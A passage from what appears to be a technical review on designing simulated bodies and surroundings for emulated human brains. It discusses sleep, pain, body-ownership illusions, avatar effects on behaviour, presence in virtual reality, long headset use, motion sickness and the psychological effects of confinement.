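An emulation without adenosine might feel alert but still need sleep. A living brain uses sleep partly to clear waste, which software doesn't need to do. It also seems to use sleep to stabilize memories and readjust the strength of connections between neurons, and an emulation that learns as the original did would probably need that too. Living people who stay awake for several days become irritable, make mistakes and sometimes hallucinate. Nobody knows how much of this would remain without adenosine.

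For a run of a few hours, operators can avoid the problem by starting from a saved state in which the person is well rested. For longer runs, the body simulator should supply the daily changes in temperature and cortisol, and the environment simulator should supply bright days, dark nights and somewhere comfortable to lie down. All of these have to follow the emulation's own clock, so at a hundred times normal speed a day and night would last 14.4 minutes of real time.

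### Whether to include pain and illness

Pain protects the body. People born without it bite their tongues, burn their hands and wear out their joints, but lacking pain doesn't seem to stop them from thinking or forming relationships normally. A simulated body need not suffer any damage, so it has much less need for pain. Nerve fibres that signal injury are also mostly quiet in a healthy body, so leaving them silent would be less abnormal than removing signals from touch or the heart.

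Mild pain may still be worth keeping. A person who feels nothing when her hand hits a door may become careless, which would matter if she later controlled a robot. Exercise and spicy food would also feel odd without any discomfort. The body simulator could provide a brief sting with a firm upper limit and no lasting ache, and let the person switch it off.

Someone who had chronic pain before the scan is a harder case. Matching the original body would mean reproducing the pain, which few people would want. But even a healthy simulated body might not end the pain, because long-lasting pain can change the spinal cord and brain, and an accurate scan would copy those changes.

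There is even less reason to simulate illness realistically. When doctors give healthy volunteers a small dose of bacterial toxin, the immune response can make them tired, sad and withdrawn within hours. Some patients become depressed when they take interferon, an immune signalling molecule, as a medicine. A body simulator with a slightly excessive immune signal could therefore cause a depression that looks like a reaction to being emulated. Researchers should check the simulated blood for such a signal before concluding that an unhappy emulation is grieving for its old life.

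## Making a virtual body feel like one's own, and what a different body changes

A simulated body can have a responsive pulse, accurate balance and a full set of touch signals and still feel like somebody else's. Body ownership, the feeling that a body or body part is one's own, depends on how those signals fit together. So does agency, the feeling of causing a movement. Psychologists have studied both by giving volunteers these feelings about things that don't belong to them.

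### The rubber hand illusion

In 1998 Matthew Botvinick and Jonathan Cohen seated volunteers at a table, with one hand hidden behind a screen and a rubber hand in view. An experimenter stroked both hands with paintbrushes. When the strokes matched in time and place, most people began to feel the touch on the rubber hand and feel that the hand was theirs. If they then closed their eyes and pointed to their hidden hand, they pointed too close to the rubber one.

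*First Person Experience of Body Transfer in Virtual Reality* (Slater, Spanlang and colleagues, 2010) describes the rubber hand illusion as the brain re-evaluating probabilities. Suppose the brain starts with odds of 1 to 100 that the rubber hand belongs to the body, and each matching stroke is twice as likely if it does. After ten strokes, the odds are 2¹⁰ to 100, or about ten to one in favour. These numbers are invented, but they show how the brain could quickly come to accept an unlikely belief. The paper cites a finding that about 80% of people get the illusion in under 15 seconds if the real and rubber hands are 15 to 18 centimetres apart.

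*The building blocks of the full body ownership illusion* (Maselli and Slater, 2013) lists conditions that prevent the rubber hand illusion: out-of-step strokes on the real and rubber hands, a rubber hand that is out of reach or in an impossible posture, and an object that lacks the basic shape of a hand. A plastic-looking hand is enough to produce the illusion, although a realistic one works better. Stroking isn't essential, because the illusion also occurs when the rubber hand moves in step with the hidden real one.

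### From a hand to a whole body

Lenggenhager, Tadi and colleagues (2007), in *Video ergo sum*, tried to produce the illusion for an entire body. They filmed people from two metres behind and showed them the video in a headset, so that each person saw their own back in front of them. An experimenter stroked the person's real back, and the person saw the strokes on this virtual body. The experimenters then moved the person away and asked them to walk back to where they had stood. People who had seen and felt the strokes at the same time stopped too close to where the virtual body had been. The effect was weaker when the strokes were out of sync or when a plain block replaced the body.

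It is unclear whether these people felt that they owned the body in front of them. Maselli and Slater mention the suggestion that people in these experiments merely recognized themselves, as they would in a mirror. The review *Multisensory and Sensorimotor Integration in the Embodied Self* distinguishes this "out-of-body" illusion from "body-swapping" illusions, in which people look down and see another body where their own should be. An emulated person would normally look out through the eyes of the simulated body, so the body-swapping experiments are more relevant.

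Petkova and Ehrsson (2008), in *If I Were You*, mounted two cameras on the head of a male mannequin, pointing down at its body, and sent the video to a headset worn by volunteers. When the volunteers looked down, they saw the mannequin's belly in place of their own while an experimenter stroked both bellies. They tended to agree that the mannequin's body was theirs after two minutes of matching strokes, but not after mismatched strokes.

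The experimenters then drew a knife across the mannequin's belly and measured how much the volunteers sweated. The ten volunteers in this test reacted more strongly after matching strokes than after mismatched ones, and more strongly to the knife than to a spoon. In another test, strokes on the hands alone made people react to a knife at the belly, so the feeling of ownership had spread to the whole body. When a green box of the same size replaced the mannequin, it made no difference whether the strokes matched.

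In the last experiment, 20 volunteers shook hands with an experimenter whose helmet cameras showed them the scene from her point of view, including their own bodies standing opposite. While squeezing hands in time with her, the volunteers sweated more when the knife came near her wrist than when it came near their own.

Slater and colleagues used a virtual body less like the volunteer's own and got a result that didn't fit the earlier findings. They put 24 men in a virtual room where a woman stroked the shoulder of a seated girl. Half of the men saw the room through the girl's eyes and half from a seat beside her. The men felt strokes that were either in time with the ones they saw or out of time, and the girl's head either followed their movements or moved independently. After about seven minutes, every man's viewpoint rose to the ceiling, from where he saw the woman slap the girl.

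People's hearts slow briefly when they see something unpleasant. This slowing was greater in the men who had earlier looked through the girl's eyes, and they also gave higher ratings for the feeling that her body was theirs. Matching touch had a weaker effect on the ratings and no effect on heart rate. Head movement had little effect on either. None of the men gave the maximum rating of ten, so even the strongest illusion was partial.

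Maselli and Slater wanted to explain why touch had mattered so much for the mannequin and so little for the girl. They divided 54 people into six groups of nine and gave each group a different combination of viewpoint, touch, head tracking and appearance. A virtual ball bounced off the virtual chest while a vest vibrated against the real one. Later, the virtual legs slid a metre away from the body and came back.

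People who saw a realistic body through its own eyes felt some ownership of it whether or not the vibrations matched the ball. Ownership fell sharply when the body was 40 centimetres to the side, even when everything else matched. A plastic-looking body also scored lower when Maselli and Slater compared its nine users with all 36 people who saw a realistic body from the same viewpoint, but when they compared groups of nine, the difference could have been due to chance.

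The study's physiological evidence is weak. The sliding legs affected heart rate about equally in all conditions, and a link between heart rate and ownership appeared only in a statistical model fitted to 18 people. When volunteers could look around freely, several still felt that the ball was causing the vibrations on their chest, although the two were unrelated. This result is more interesting for a designer, because it suggests that people can overlook some errors in a virtual body that already feels like their own.

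### What a body needs, and how late it can be

The first requirement is that the person sees from the position of the virtual body's eyes. The body should also look roughly human and lie in the position the person feels their own body to be in. If these conditions are met and the body looks realistic, touch can be an imperfect match for what the person sees. If the body looks crude or lies slightly out of place, touch or movement must be synchronized with what the person sees. The experiment in *Those are Your Legs* supports these requirements. Viewpoint, resemblance to real legs, and strokes that matched the ones people saw each added to their sense of owning a pair of virtual legs.

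A body can feel like one's own even when it is a very different size. Piryankova, Wong and colleagues (2014), in *Owning an Overweight or Underweight Body*, found that women could feel ownership of virtual bodies considerably larger or smaller than their own. In *Being Barbie*, people even felt that they owned the body of a doll. Most did not notice how tiny it was and felt that they were in a giant world, where a familiar pencil looked enormous. If an emulated person complains that the furniture is too big, the cause may therefore be that their virtual body is too small.

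Sotaro Shimada's group in Japan measured how long a delay it takes to weaken these feelings. The rubber hand illusion weakened when volunteers saw the stroke more than about 300 milliseconds after they felt it. When volunteers moved their own hand and watched an artificial one copy it, ownership faded at delays of more than about 200 milliseconds, but a feeling of control lasted until roughly 500. These are averages for small groups, and people can notice much shorter delays without losing either feeling.

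People can therefore feel ownership without agency, or agency without ownership, and they can also feel agency over things they did not do. *We Wait* describes an experiment by Domna Banakou and Mel Slater in which volunteers controlled a virtual body that then spoke by itself. The volunteers felt as if they had spoken, and their own speech changed afterwards. In a later version, neither the volunteers nor the virtual body moved, and the only link between them was matching touch. The volunteers still felt responsible for the virtual body's speech, but their own speech did not change.

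An emulated person could make the same mistake if a body simulator filled in part of their movement. Hand-built controllers produced the walking in the fly simulations, and an emulated woman whose gait came from such a controller might sincerely say she was doing the walking herself. To find out whether her brain controls her legs, engineers will have to examine the signals as well as ask her.

### How much of the illusion is suggestion

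In 2020 Peter Lush and colleagues argued that the rubber hand illusion may be largely a response to suggestion. They tested 353 people on the illusion and on how readily they have experiences that someone suggests to them, such as an arm becoming too heavy to lift. More suggestible people reported a stronger illusion. On this view, many volunteers work out what they are supposed to feel and then actually feel it, without consciously trying to please.

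In a separate study, Lush described the procedure to people and asked what they would expect to feel. They expected ownership when the strokes matched, less of it when the strokes didn't, and little of what the control statements describe. Earlier experiments, including Petkova and Ehrsson's, relied on mismatched strokes and control statements to rule out suggestion, but these controls do little to rule it out if volunteers expect a weaker effect in the control condition.

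Henrik Ehrsson and colleagues replied by reanalyzing the same data. Suggestible people had also given higher ratings after mismatched strokes and to the control statements, so they seemed to agree more with everything. Suggestibility hardly predicted the difference in ratings between matched and mismatched strokes, the usual measure of the illusion. Lush and Anil Seth answered that expectation could produce that difference too. Slater and Ehrsson then showed that matched strokes raised the ratings at every level of suggestibility, including the lowest.

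That last result makes it unlikely that suggestibility explains the whole illusion, but it can't rule out expectation, because an unsuggestible person can also guess which answer is expected. Experiments by Marie Chancel and Ehrsson make guessing harder. Volunteers saw two rubber hands, each stroked with a slightly different delay, and said which felt more like their own. Differences as small as 50 milliseconds affected their choices. Volunteers who noticed the delay could have based their answers on it rather than on a feeling of ownership, but the results fit a perceptual process better than a general wish to please.

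Timing and viewpoint probably do affect ownership, but ratings exaggerate how strong it is, and even those are not very high. Mottelson, Muresan and colleagues, in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of the Effectiveness of Body Ownership Illusions*, reviewed 111 papers on virtual reality and concluded that virtual bodies generally produce a modest feeling of ownership.

### When there is no other body

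Every volunteer in these experiments had a real body that conflicted with the virtual one. The muscles of a hidden hand still send signals about its position, and the person remembers putting on the headset. *I am where I believe my body is* notes that when a rubber hand lies beside the real one, people often feel that the real hand is no longer theirs. The brain seems to need to disown one hand to adopt another.

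An emulated person would have no hidden hand, because everything they saw and felt would come from the same simulated body. They would have little evidence that their real body was somewhere else, so in the betting example the odds would start near even instead of at 1 to 100. They should therefore feel ownership of the body more easily than someone using a headset does, and "illusion" might be the wrong word for that feeling, since this would be the only body they had.

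An emulated person would still remember their old body. Someone who had long arms for forty years will expect to reach the top shelf, even with shorter virtual arms. Such expectations should weaken with use, but on the first day they could make even a well-made body feel wrong.

Losing the sense of owning a body would also be worse for an emulated person than for a laboratory volunteer. When the illusion breaks down, the volunteer goes back to feeling an ordinary body in a chair. The emulated person would have no other body to go back to, and might feel adrift, as Ian Waterman did at first.

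The timing limits also apply differently to an emulated person. A body simulator can compute sight and touch together, so it should have no trouble keeping them within 300 milliseconds of each other. But it can't avoid some delay between the brain's command and all the resulting signals. For a headset user, a late picture conflicts with muscle signals that arrive on time. For an emulated person, the muscle signals would be late too. They would match the picture, which might protect the sense of ownership, but the whole body would respond sluggishly, which could weaken the sense of agency. Until someone can test this, 200 milliseconds is a sensible upper limit on the delay for voluntary movement, though balance reflexes need a far shorter one.

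### Behaving like the body one has

If a simulated body comes to feel like the person's own, its appearance may influence them. In 2007 Nick Yee and Jeremy Bailenson named this the Proteus effect, after a Greek god who changed shape. They randomly assigned volunteers virtual bodies (avatars) and showed them their avatars in a virtual mirror. In the first experiment, 32 people had avatars with attractive or unattractive faces and then met a stranger. In the second, 50 people had avatars that were taller than, shorter than or the same height as a stranger's, and bargained with the stranger over $100.

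| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Distance from the stranger | 0.98 metres with an attractive face, 1.74 with an unattractive one |
| Pieces of personal information shared | 7.2 with an attractive face, 5.4 with an unattractive one |
| Share kept in their second offer | About $61 for tall avatars, $52 for short ones |
| Accepted an unfair offer of $25 | 38% of tall avatars, 31% of equal height, 72% of short ones |

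The stranger worked for the experimenters and could not see which face or height a volunteer had, so the volunteers were not responding to different treatment. People in tall avatars accepted the unfair offer about as often as those in avatars of equal height, but people in short avatars accepted it roughly twice as often.

Yee and Bailenson explained the effect by self-perception, the theory that people infer their own attitudes partly by observing themselves. The same theory can explain why Valins's false heartbeats made pictures seem more attractive. Other researchers think that an avatar just brings a stereotype to mind, as a picture of a doctor might. Only the self-perception explanation predicts that a body that feels like one's own should have more influence than a picture of it.

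The average effect is modest. In *Five canonical findings from 30 years of psychological experimentation in virtual reality*, Bailenson, DeVeaux and colleagues (2025) cite a meta-analysis of 46 experiments that found average effects between 0.22 and 0.26, with an overall correlation of r = 0.24. For two equal groups, that converts to a difference of d = 2r/√(1 − r²), or about half a standard deviation. With a difference that size, a randomly chosen person in a tall avatar would bargain harder than a randomly chosen person in a short one about 64 times in 100, compared with 50 if height had no effect.

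Even this is probably an overestimate, because small studies tended to report larger effects, which often means that those finding no effect went unpublished. A correction for missing studies lowered r to 0.18, or about 60 times in 100. A second meta-analysis, of 56 experiments, found an average of 0.23 and a stronger effect in headsets than on flat screens. Bailenson and colleagues list the influence of avatars among the field's most reliable findings, but Bailenson helped discover the effect, and they chose the list partly by their own judgement.

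Individual results are much less reliable. Martin Kocur's group had found that muscular avatars made exercise feel easier, but when 32 people cycled in virtual reality, athletic avatars changed neither their heart rate nor how hard the effort felt. In *Investigating the Impact of Customized Avatars and the Proteus Effect*, Kocur, Kloss and colleagues (2025) suspected that those cyclists had not identified with their avatars, so they let 24 people design some of their avatars and assigned them others. An athletic avatar lowered people's heart rate while they held weights, but only if they had designed it themselves. With so few people and several outcomes, this result could be due to chance. But it agrees with the prediction from self-perception, and it suggests that an emulated person, who would identify with a body far more than any headset user does, might be more influenced by it.

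### Race, and the body of Einstein

Some experiments have looked for changes in attitudes or reasoning, which matter more for an emulation than changes in how hard someone bargains. In one experiment summarized by UWE (the University of the West of England), light-skinned Spanish women used dark-skinned or light-skinned avatars. Those with dark-skinned avatars then showed less racial bias on an implicit association test, which measures how quickly people pair faces of different races with pleasant and unpleasant words.

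An earlier experiment by Victoria Groom, Bailenson and Clifford Nass had found the opposite. People with a black avatar during a virtual job interview showed more bias in favour of white people than those with a white one. The situations may explain the difference, since interviews tend to make people worry about how others judge them. In a later experiment by Banakou and Slater's group, which way a black virtual body shifted people's attitudes depended on how pleasantly the surrounding virtual people behaved.

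In 2018 Banakou, Kishore and Slater gave 30 young men a virtual body, either Albert Einstein's or that of an ordinary young man. The men given Einstein's body improved more on a planning puzzle, mainly if they had low self-esteem, and showed less bias against old people. A few minutes in Einstein's body can't have made the men more intelligent, so they probably tried harder or gave up less easily. Tests of an emulated person's reasoning before and after a change of body should show a similar difference, even if the brain emulation has not changed.

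Such effects can be stronger when the avatar looks like its user. In an experiment by Fox, Bailenson and Tricase (2013), women who wore sexualized avatars thought more about their bodies afterwards than women who wore ordinary ones. Those whose sexualized avatars also had their own faces were more likely to accept false beliefs that excuse rape.

### Whether the effects last

Some effects outlast the session by at least a few minutes. Stanford Magazine's *Seeing Is Believing* reports that people who had used tall avatars still bargained harder afterwards, when they were face to face with a real person. But only five of the 46 experiments in the first meta-analysis measured behaviour after people had left the avatar, which is too few to estimate how quickly the effect wears off.

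The best evidence for a longer effect comes from Banakou, Hanumanthu and Slater, who gave 90 white women a black or a white virtual body for one, two or three sessions. The women who had been in a black body still showed less implicit bias a week after the last session. Three sessions reduced bias no more than one did.

Longer experiments have mostly measured other things. In an eight-week Stanford course, 81 students met regularly in virtual reality, with avatars that either resembled them or all looked alike. Their sense of presence and their enjoyment rose over the weeks with both kinds of avatar. Students felt more strongly that the avatar was themselves when it resembled them, but they enjoyed the identical avatars more. They spent only hours in a virtual body over the two months, and returned to their real bodies after each session.

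Online games provide longer exposure but weaker evidence. Yee, Bailenson and Ducheneaut (2009), in *The proteus effect*, extended the research to an online game and found that players with taller characters performed better. But players choose their own characters, and ambitious people may prefer tall ones. Bailenson and colleagues warn that using an avatar for long stretches has consequences, but add that studies of perspective-taking in virtual reality mostly lack long-term evidence.

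The short studies can't show what would happen to someone who never leaves the body, because that depends on how quickly the body's effects wear off. Suppose each day in the body shifts a trait by an amount p, and a fraction k of the accumulated shift wears off each day. The total shift levels off at p/k. If p is a twentieth of a standard deviation and half of the shift wears off each day, the total never exceeds a tenth of a standard deviation, which nobody would notice. If only a twentieth wears off each day, the total grows to a full standard deviation, and the person's friends would notice the change.

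A headset user sees their own face in the bathroom mirror every evening, which probably keeps k high. An emulated person would see the new face there. They might stop noticing it within a week, in which case p would shrink too. But other people would keep responding to it. Yee and Bailenson hid the avatars from the stranger to exclude such responses, but in a shared virtual world people would respond to each other's avatars every day. If a woman looks twenty, colleagues may explain things to her that she has known for decades, and after some years of this she might become less sure of herself.

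### A copy, a generic body or a chosen one

A copy of the original body is the best starting point. It requires the least relearning and removes most of the reason for a Proteus effect, because any influence the person's looks have on them has already shaped the character the emulation is supposed to preserve. The copy should match the person's height, apparent age, sex, skin colour, face and voice, since people react to these, but an internal organ such as the liver can be generic. According to research reviewed in *CyberSelf* (2026), likeness in appearance, voice and identity also strengthens the feeling of having the body.

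A generic human body is good enough for an hour's test. Within minutes, people come to feel that a stranger's body is their own, and any effect on their behaviour is likely to be small. Over years, a generic body would make everyone who uses it look alike. It would also be a considerable change for most people, because "generic" usually means young, fit and of no particular background. Someone who has only a generic body might therefore gradually become more like their idea of a person with that body.

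The effects of a chosen body are harder to judge. Kocur and colleagues cite findings that people identify more with avatars they have designed, and that a realistically improved version of oneself can help with exercise. Avatars with an ideal body that the person could never reach had bad effects, apparently because they made the gap between the person and the ideal more obvious. An emulated person could have the ideal body every day, which might close that gap, but they would still remember what they used to look like, so it might remain.

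Some people should not have to begin with an exact copy of their body. A transgender woman who had long wanted a different body, or a man with severe burns, could find such a copy distressing. Their own wishes are a better guide than the scan, so they should choose the virtual body before being scanned and, if possible, spend time in it using a headset.

Other features can change later, once the person has lived in the copied body long enough for friends to recognize them and for researchers to record how they think and behave. Changing one feature at a time and keeping the old body available would be prudent. Researchers should then compare the person's judgement with the earlier record, because a new body could slowly make someone more submissive or more ruthless without their noticing.

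## Building surroundings a person can live in

People using virtual reality can feel that a different body is theirs, and they can also feel that they are somewhere else, which researchers call presence. Presence normally ends when the headset comes off, but an emulated person would live in simulated surroundings all the time. Whoever designs those surroundings has to know what makes a virtual place feel real and what makes it bearable for years.

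### The two parts of presence

*Place illusion and plausibility can lead to realistic behaviour* (Slater, 2009) divides presence into two illusions: place illusion, the feeling of being in the place the system shows, and plausibility illusion, the feeling that the events there are really happening. People can have both even when they know for certain that they are not in that place and that the events are not happening.

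In the best-known example, the virtual pit, volunteers in a headset walk from an ordinary virtual room into one with a deep hole in the floor. They know the laboratory floor under them is solid, but their hearts speed up, and they tend to walk around the hole rather than across it. Michael Meehan and colleagues found in 2002 that the reaction was stronger when volunteers could feel a low wooden ledge under their feet at the edge of the virtual drop.

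An emulated person would also know that their surroundings were software. Judging by how people react to a virtual pit, this knowledge alone wouldn't stop them from caring about what happened around them, and a virtual fire could still terrify them.

Place illusion depends mainly on movement. Someone in a headset can bend down to look under a virtual table, and the picture changes as it would in a real room. The review *Virtual reality for the rehabilitation and prevention of intimate partner violence* argues that if people can use their bodies to perceive much as they normally do, the brain's most logical hypothesis is that what they perceive is really happening. *A Separate Reality*, a later account of Slater's theory, gives the example of someone who leans in to examine an object and sees pixels, which breaks the illusion.

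*A Separate Reality* gives three conditions for plausibility. The surroundings must respond to the person, some events must be directed at the person without any prompting, and a scene that imitates real life must match what the person knows about such scenes. *Encouraging bystander helping behaviour in a violent incident* describes experiments on virtual people's gaze. A string quartet seemed more plausible when the musicians occasionally looked at the listener, and so did a group of refugees on a beach when some of them returned the participant's glances.

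It is hard to predict which details people will object to. Some participants in a virtual bar complained that football fans would never drink in a place decorated like that. Doctors who saw virtual patients complained that they couldn't read the computer screen on their virtual desk. But people accepted a whale swimming between tall buildings without comment, and nobody minded chess pieces that flew to their squares. A slightly wrong copy of someone's own kitchen may therefore be harder for them to believe in than an invented place, because they know their kitchen well enough to notice the errors.

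Plausible surroundings can also be unpleasant in ways nobody planned. In a pilot study of a virtual Dire Straits concert, about half of the 20 participants perceived hostile behaviour in the audience. Some women found it a nightmare because men seemed to be staring at them, although the programmers had not written any staring into the scene. To find out how an emulated person is getting on, operators should ask what the person thinks is happening, since a problem may not appear in the program's records.

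### Which features raise presence

In *How immersive is enough?*, Cummings and Bailenson combined 115 results from 83 studies and found that more immersive technology had a medium-sized effect on presence, which by convention means a correlation of about 0.3. With an effect that size, a randomly chosen person using the more immersive system would report more presence than one using the less immersive system about two times in three. Better tracking of the user's movements, a separate picture for each eye and a wider field of view raised presence significantly more than most other improvements, including better pictures and sound.

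Slater's theory explains why tracking should matter so much. A person can explore a crude room if the view shifts correctly as the head turns, but even a detailed room looks like a picture held in front of the face if the view stays the same. The body simulator already computes where an emulated person's head and eyes are, so the environment simulator wouldn't need cameras to track them. It would have to use that information to update the scene correctly after every movement, and engineers should get this right before they spend computing power on fine visual detail.

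Most of this evidence comes from questionnaires. *A Separate Reality* cites a survey of more than 1,200 papers on measuring presence. The survey found that 86% used subjective measures and only 12% combined them with objective ones. People rating a headset are also comparing it with the real room they just left, but an emulated person could make that comparison only from memory.

Presence is a poor proxy for well-being. The women at the virtual concert felt strongly present. A later meta-analysis of immersive storytelling found that immersion greatly increased presence but had only small effects on empathy and persuasion, so even a large gain in presence may change little else about a person.

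### Days, weeks and months in a headset

Very few people have stayed in virtual reality for longer than a working day. In *12 Hours in Virtual Reality*, Nordahl, Nilsson and colleagues had two people use commercial programs for 12 hours and measured their sickness every hour. Both had only mild symptoms. Steinicke and Bruder (2015) report in *Im Selbstversuch 24 Stunden in der virtuellen Realität* that Steinicke spent 24 hours in a virtual world, in two-hour sessions with ten-minute breaks. Several times he was confused about whether he was in the virtual world or the real one.

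In 2016 the artist Thorsten Wiedemann spent 48 hours in a virtual reality headset as a performance. According to The Independent's *Man spends 48 hours immersed in virtual reality in artistic experiment*, he had no headaches or nausea, but a panic attack after 25 hours almost made him stop. He told Motherboard that he had two attacks, and that he normally had one every couple of years. He relied on a trusted guide, Sara Vogl, who told Vice that encouragement from online visitors had greatly supported them both.

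Sarah Jones, a British academic, spent two days in a virtual-reality headset in 2017. She told members of Parliament that she had wondered whether she would wake up not knowing she was in a virtual world, but that this hadn't happened. Jak Wilmot, who runs a virtual-reality studio in Atlanta, spent a week in a headset in 2019. The journalist Ross Kelly reports that neither recorded any damaging effects. These were enthusiasts who had chosen the experience, often with an audience. One panic attack in a man prone to them could have had many causes.

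Biener, Kalamkar and colleagues ran a much better study, *Quantifying the Effects of Working in VR for One Week* (2022). Sixteen university employees did their own work for five eight-hour days in a headset and five at an ordinary screen, with the same keyboard and a display of similar size. Half started with the headset. Two more people dropped out on their first day in virtual reality. The headset's weight triggered a migraine in one, and the other became anxious, nauseated and disoriented after about two hours.

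| Average over the week | Ordinary screen | Headset |
|---|---|---|
| Task load | 34.4 | 46.5 |
| Usability of the system | 73.9 | 54.7 |
| Frustration (1 to 7) | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Own productivity, as rated (1 to 7) | 4.9 | 4.1 |
| Well-being (1 to 7) | 5.3 | 4.3 |
| Simulator sickness | 9.2 | 34.3 |
| Typing speed, words per minute | 46.9 | 43.1 |

Anxiety was also higher in the headset. Heart rate showed no clear difference, but the researchers lost six people's heart data to technical faults. Eye strain eased faster over the week in the headset than at the screen. Sickness also seemed to ease, but the trend was too weak to rule out chance.

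Most of these differences probably come from the headset rather than from being in a virtual place. Eleven of the 16 complained about comfort, and the single question on well-being was only about how comfortable people had been. An emulated person would have no headset weighing on their face and need not see the world at low resolution. The complaints about isolation are more relevant. Three people found it "a bit scary" that they couldn't see who else was in the room, although nine liked being cut off because it helped them concentrate.

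Biener and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which 27 people worked for eight hours in a virtual office and eight in a real one. They had more lapses of attention in the virtual office. The researchers concluded that people's emotional needs mattered from the start, while a sense of belonging mattered only during long-term use. A short test could therefore miss the effects of loneliness on an emulation.

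Some studies have lasted longer than a week, but their participants spent much less time in the headset. *Long-Term Experiences From Working with Extended Reality in the Wild* (Biener, Winston and colleagues, 2025) mentions two in which a total of more than 200 students met in virtual reality once a week for eight weeks. To learn about heavier use, Biener and colleagues interviewed ten people who had used Apple's Vision Pro regularly for at least six months. Four used it every day for at least five hours. Six had grown used to its weight, though another still got a headache after an hour. Nine said they did not feel isolated, and the tenth said he did but didn't mind.

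Most buyers who hated the headset would have stopped using it before anyone could interview them. The ten also controlled how much of the real world they saw. They usually let it show when other people were around, and they ended each day in their own homes. Their experience shows that some people can spend much of their waking life looking at artificial surroundings without obvious harm if they can leave.

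### Why virtual reality makes people sick

A person on a virtual roller coaster sees a steep descent while their inner ear senses only that they are sitting in a chair. According to the leading theory of motion sickness, people feel ill when signals from different senses conflict with each other and with what the brain has learned to expect. People without a working inner ear rarely get motion sick, which is good evidence for this theory. According to a rival theory, motion sickness comes from the difficulty of keeping one's balance in unfamiliar conditions.

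In *Just Roll with It* (2025), each extra minute in virtual reality raised the odds of reporting worse sickness by 11%, while repeated exposure cut the odds by 75%. At that rate, the odds would be about 2.8 times as high after ten minutes and more than 500 times as high after an hour. The rise presumably levels off, since some people work in headsets all day, but studies disagree about when. Zielasko (2025) cites one in which fighter pilots' symptoms rose steadily over three hours. The evidence on repeated sessions is more consistent. *Beyond the Lab* (2026) cites laboratory findings that sickness declines with repeated exposure and that the improvement can carry over to new virtual content.

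If the conflict theory is right, an emulated person wouldn't need to adapt, because a good simulator would derive both visual and balance signals from the same simulated head. An emulated woman walking across a room should feel no sicker than she did in life. She might still feel ill on a virtual boat in a storm, because a real storm produces the same conflict. Designers could prevent this by calming the sea.

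If a designer simplified the balance signals to a constant one for an upright, motionless head, the motion sickness would return. Whenever the person walked or turned, they would see movement but their inner ear would signal none. The same mismatch occurs in a virtual reality headset, but an emulated person would have no headset to take off. Flying or jumping instantly from place to place could cause similar trouble, so the person should start by walking.

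### What confinement does over months

People have lived for a year in small, unchanging places with few companions, though nobody has lived that long in virtual reality. Their senses work normally and receive a full range of signals, unlike those of the volunteers in the laboratory deprivation experiments. If they still deteriorate, an emulation could too, even in surroundings that look and feel perfect.

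Staff who stay at Antarctic stations through the winter can't leave for months. Many sleep badly, become irritable and find it hard to concentrate. The anthropologist Lawrence Palinkas and his colleagues found that about one person in twenty they studied at American stations developed a psychiatric disorder, although the programme had screened everyone beforehand. Others thrive, and Palinkas also found that navy men who had wintered in Antarctica later had fewer hospital admissions than men who had qualified for the same work but gone elsewhere.

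Alexander Stahn and colleagues (2019) scanned nine people before and after 14 months at a German Antarctic station. Their dentate gyrus, a part of the hippocampus involved in forming memories, had shrunk by about 7% relative to that of people who stayed at home. The cause is uncertain because the study was so small and the nine people lived with darkness and cold as well as monotony.

The Mars-500 experiment involved neither cold nor danger. From June 2010 to November 2011, six men simulated a flight to Mars by living in windowless modules in Moscow, and all six completed the 520 days. They had private cabins, regular work and exercise equipment, but could talk to the outside only with a delay that grew as the imaginary ship moved away.

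Mathias Basner and colleagues tracked their sleep, movement and mood throughout. As the months passed, the men moved less while awake and spent more time asleep or resting. One reported symptoms of depression in 93% of the weeks. Another developed lasting insomnia and often did badly on tests of alertness, and two others drifted away from the crew's daily schedule. The two most stressed men accounted for 85% of the conflicts the crew reported. Only two of the six showed no distress or disturbed behaviour.

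A study of six carefully chosen men with no comparison group can't show how often confinement harms people, and poor lighting may explain some of the sleep problems. But the results do show that good food, useful work and a complete set of senses don't guarantee that a healthy man will be well after 17 months in the same few rooms. The men also differed so much that a specification based on their average would have suited hardly any of them.

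### What the surroundings should include

An environment simulator can supply space more easily than any polar station. The designer should let the person go outdoors, with changing weather and places they haven't seen before. Scenery alone is unlikely to be enough. One Vision Pro user said the novelty of the immersive landscapes had worn off, and another would have preferred plain black. Things the person can change, such as a garden or a half-built boat, should hold their interest longer.

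Natural scenery is a sensible default setting. Biener and colleagues cite experiments in which virtual nature reduced stress and improved mood, though in one of them people worked better in a virtual office. *Virtual Reality and Artificial Intelligence as Psychological Countermeasures in Space* (2025), a review of virtual reality for isolated groups, reports that people found natural scenes more immersive than an indoor one, but that preferences varied greatly from person to person. The emulated person should therefore be able to choose and rearrange their surroundings, and should have an office as well as natural scenery.

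Being able to leave matters even more than the choice of scenery. The Mars-500 crew could have walked out and Wiedemann could have taken off his headset, but an emulated person can't do either. The nearest equivalents are a way to contact someone outside at any time and a right to have the program paused. Neither should require the operators' approval, because a person in distress might otherwise have to persuade the people who caused the distress to help.

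A simulated door isn't enough to give an emulated person privacy, because the supervising program collects diagnostic data that operators could use to watch the person at every moment, even in bed. A reasonable rule would be to monitor a few signs of distress that the person agreed to in advance, and to look at anything else only with permission or in an emergency.

Other people are the hardest thing to supply. In one of the isolation studies, participants who could choose how to use their virtual-reality equipment downloaded games to play with one another. *A Separate Reality* argues that software-controlled characters can also make people feel they are with someone if the characters respond and move as expected. The experiments behind that claim were short, however, and such characters may not remain good company over many years.

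An emulated person also needs company that runs at roughly the same speed. To an emulation running a hundred times faster than normal, a friend outside who takes ten seconds to answer would seem to take almost 17 minutes. They could exchange letters but could hardly hold a conversation. A fast emulation would need other emulated people to live with, and enough of them that two who had quarrelled could avoid each other. Otherwise, the operators should slow it down to normal speed often enough for it to see its friends outside.

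## Which flaws in a simulated world a person can detect

An emulated person might notice that a shadow lags behind the branch that casts it, or that a corridor is a little shorter than it was yesterday. Every environment simulator will make errors like these, because avoiding them all would take too much computing. Designers therefore need to know which errors people can detect and whether detecting them does harm.

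### How researchers measure a detection threshold

If an experimenter asks whether something looked wrong, cautious people say no whenever they are unsure. Researchers therefore prefer to make people choose between two options. In *Perceptual Requirements for Low-Latency Head-Mounted Displays*, Penner, D'Angelo and colleagues (2026) used this method to measure how far a picture can lag behind a head movement before people can tell.

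Each of 30 participants bit on a bar that held their eyes in a known position, then turned their head from side to side in front of a virtual city. They saw the city twice, once with a delay and once without, and chose the version that looked more stable. Software varied the delay, mostly using values near the person's limit. After 200 trials, the researchers calculated the person's detection threshold, defined as the delay at which they would choose correctly 75% of the time.

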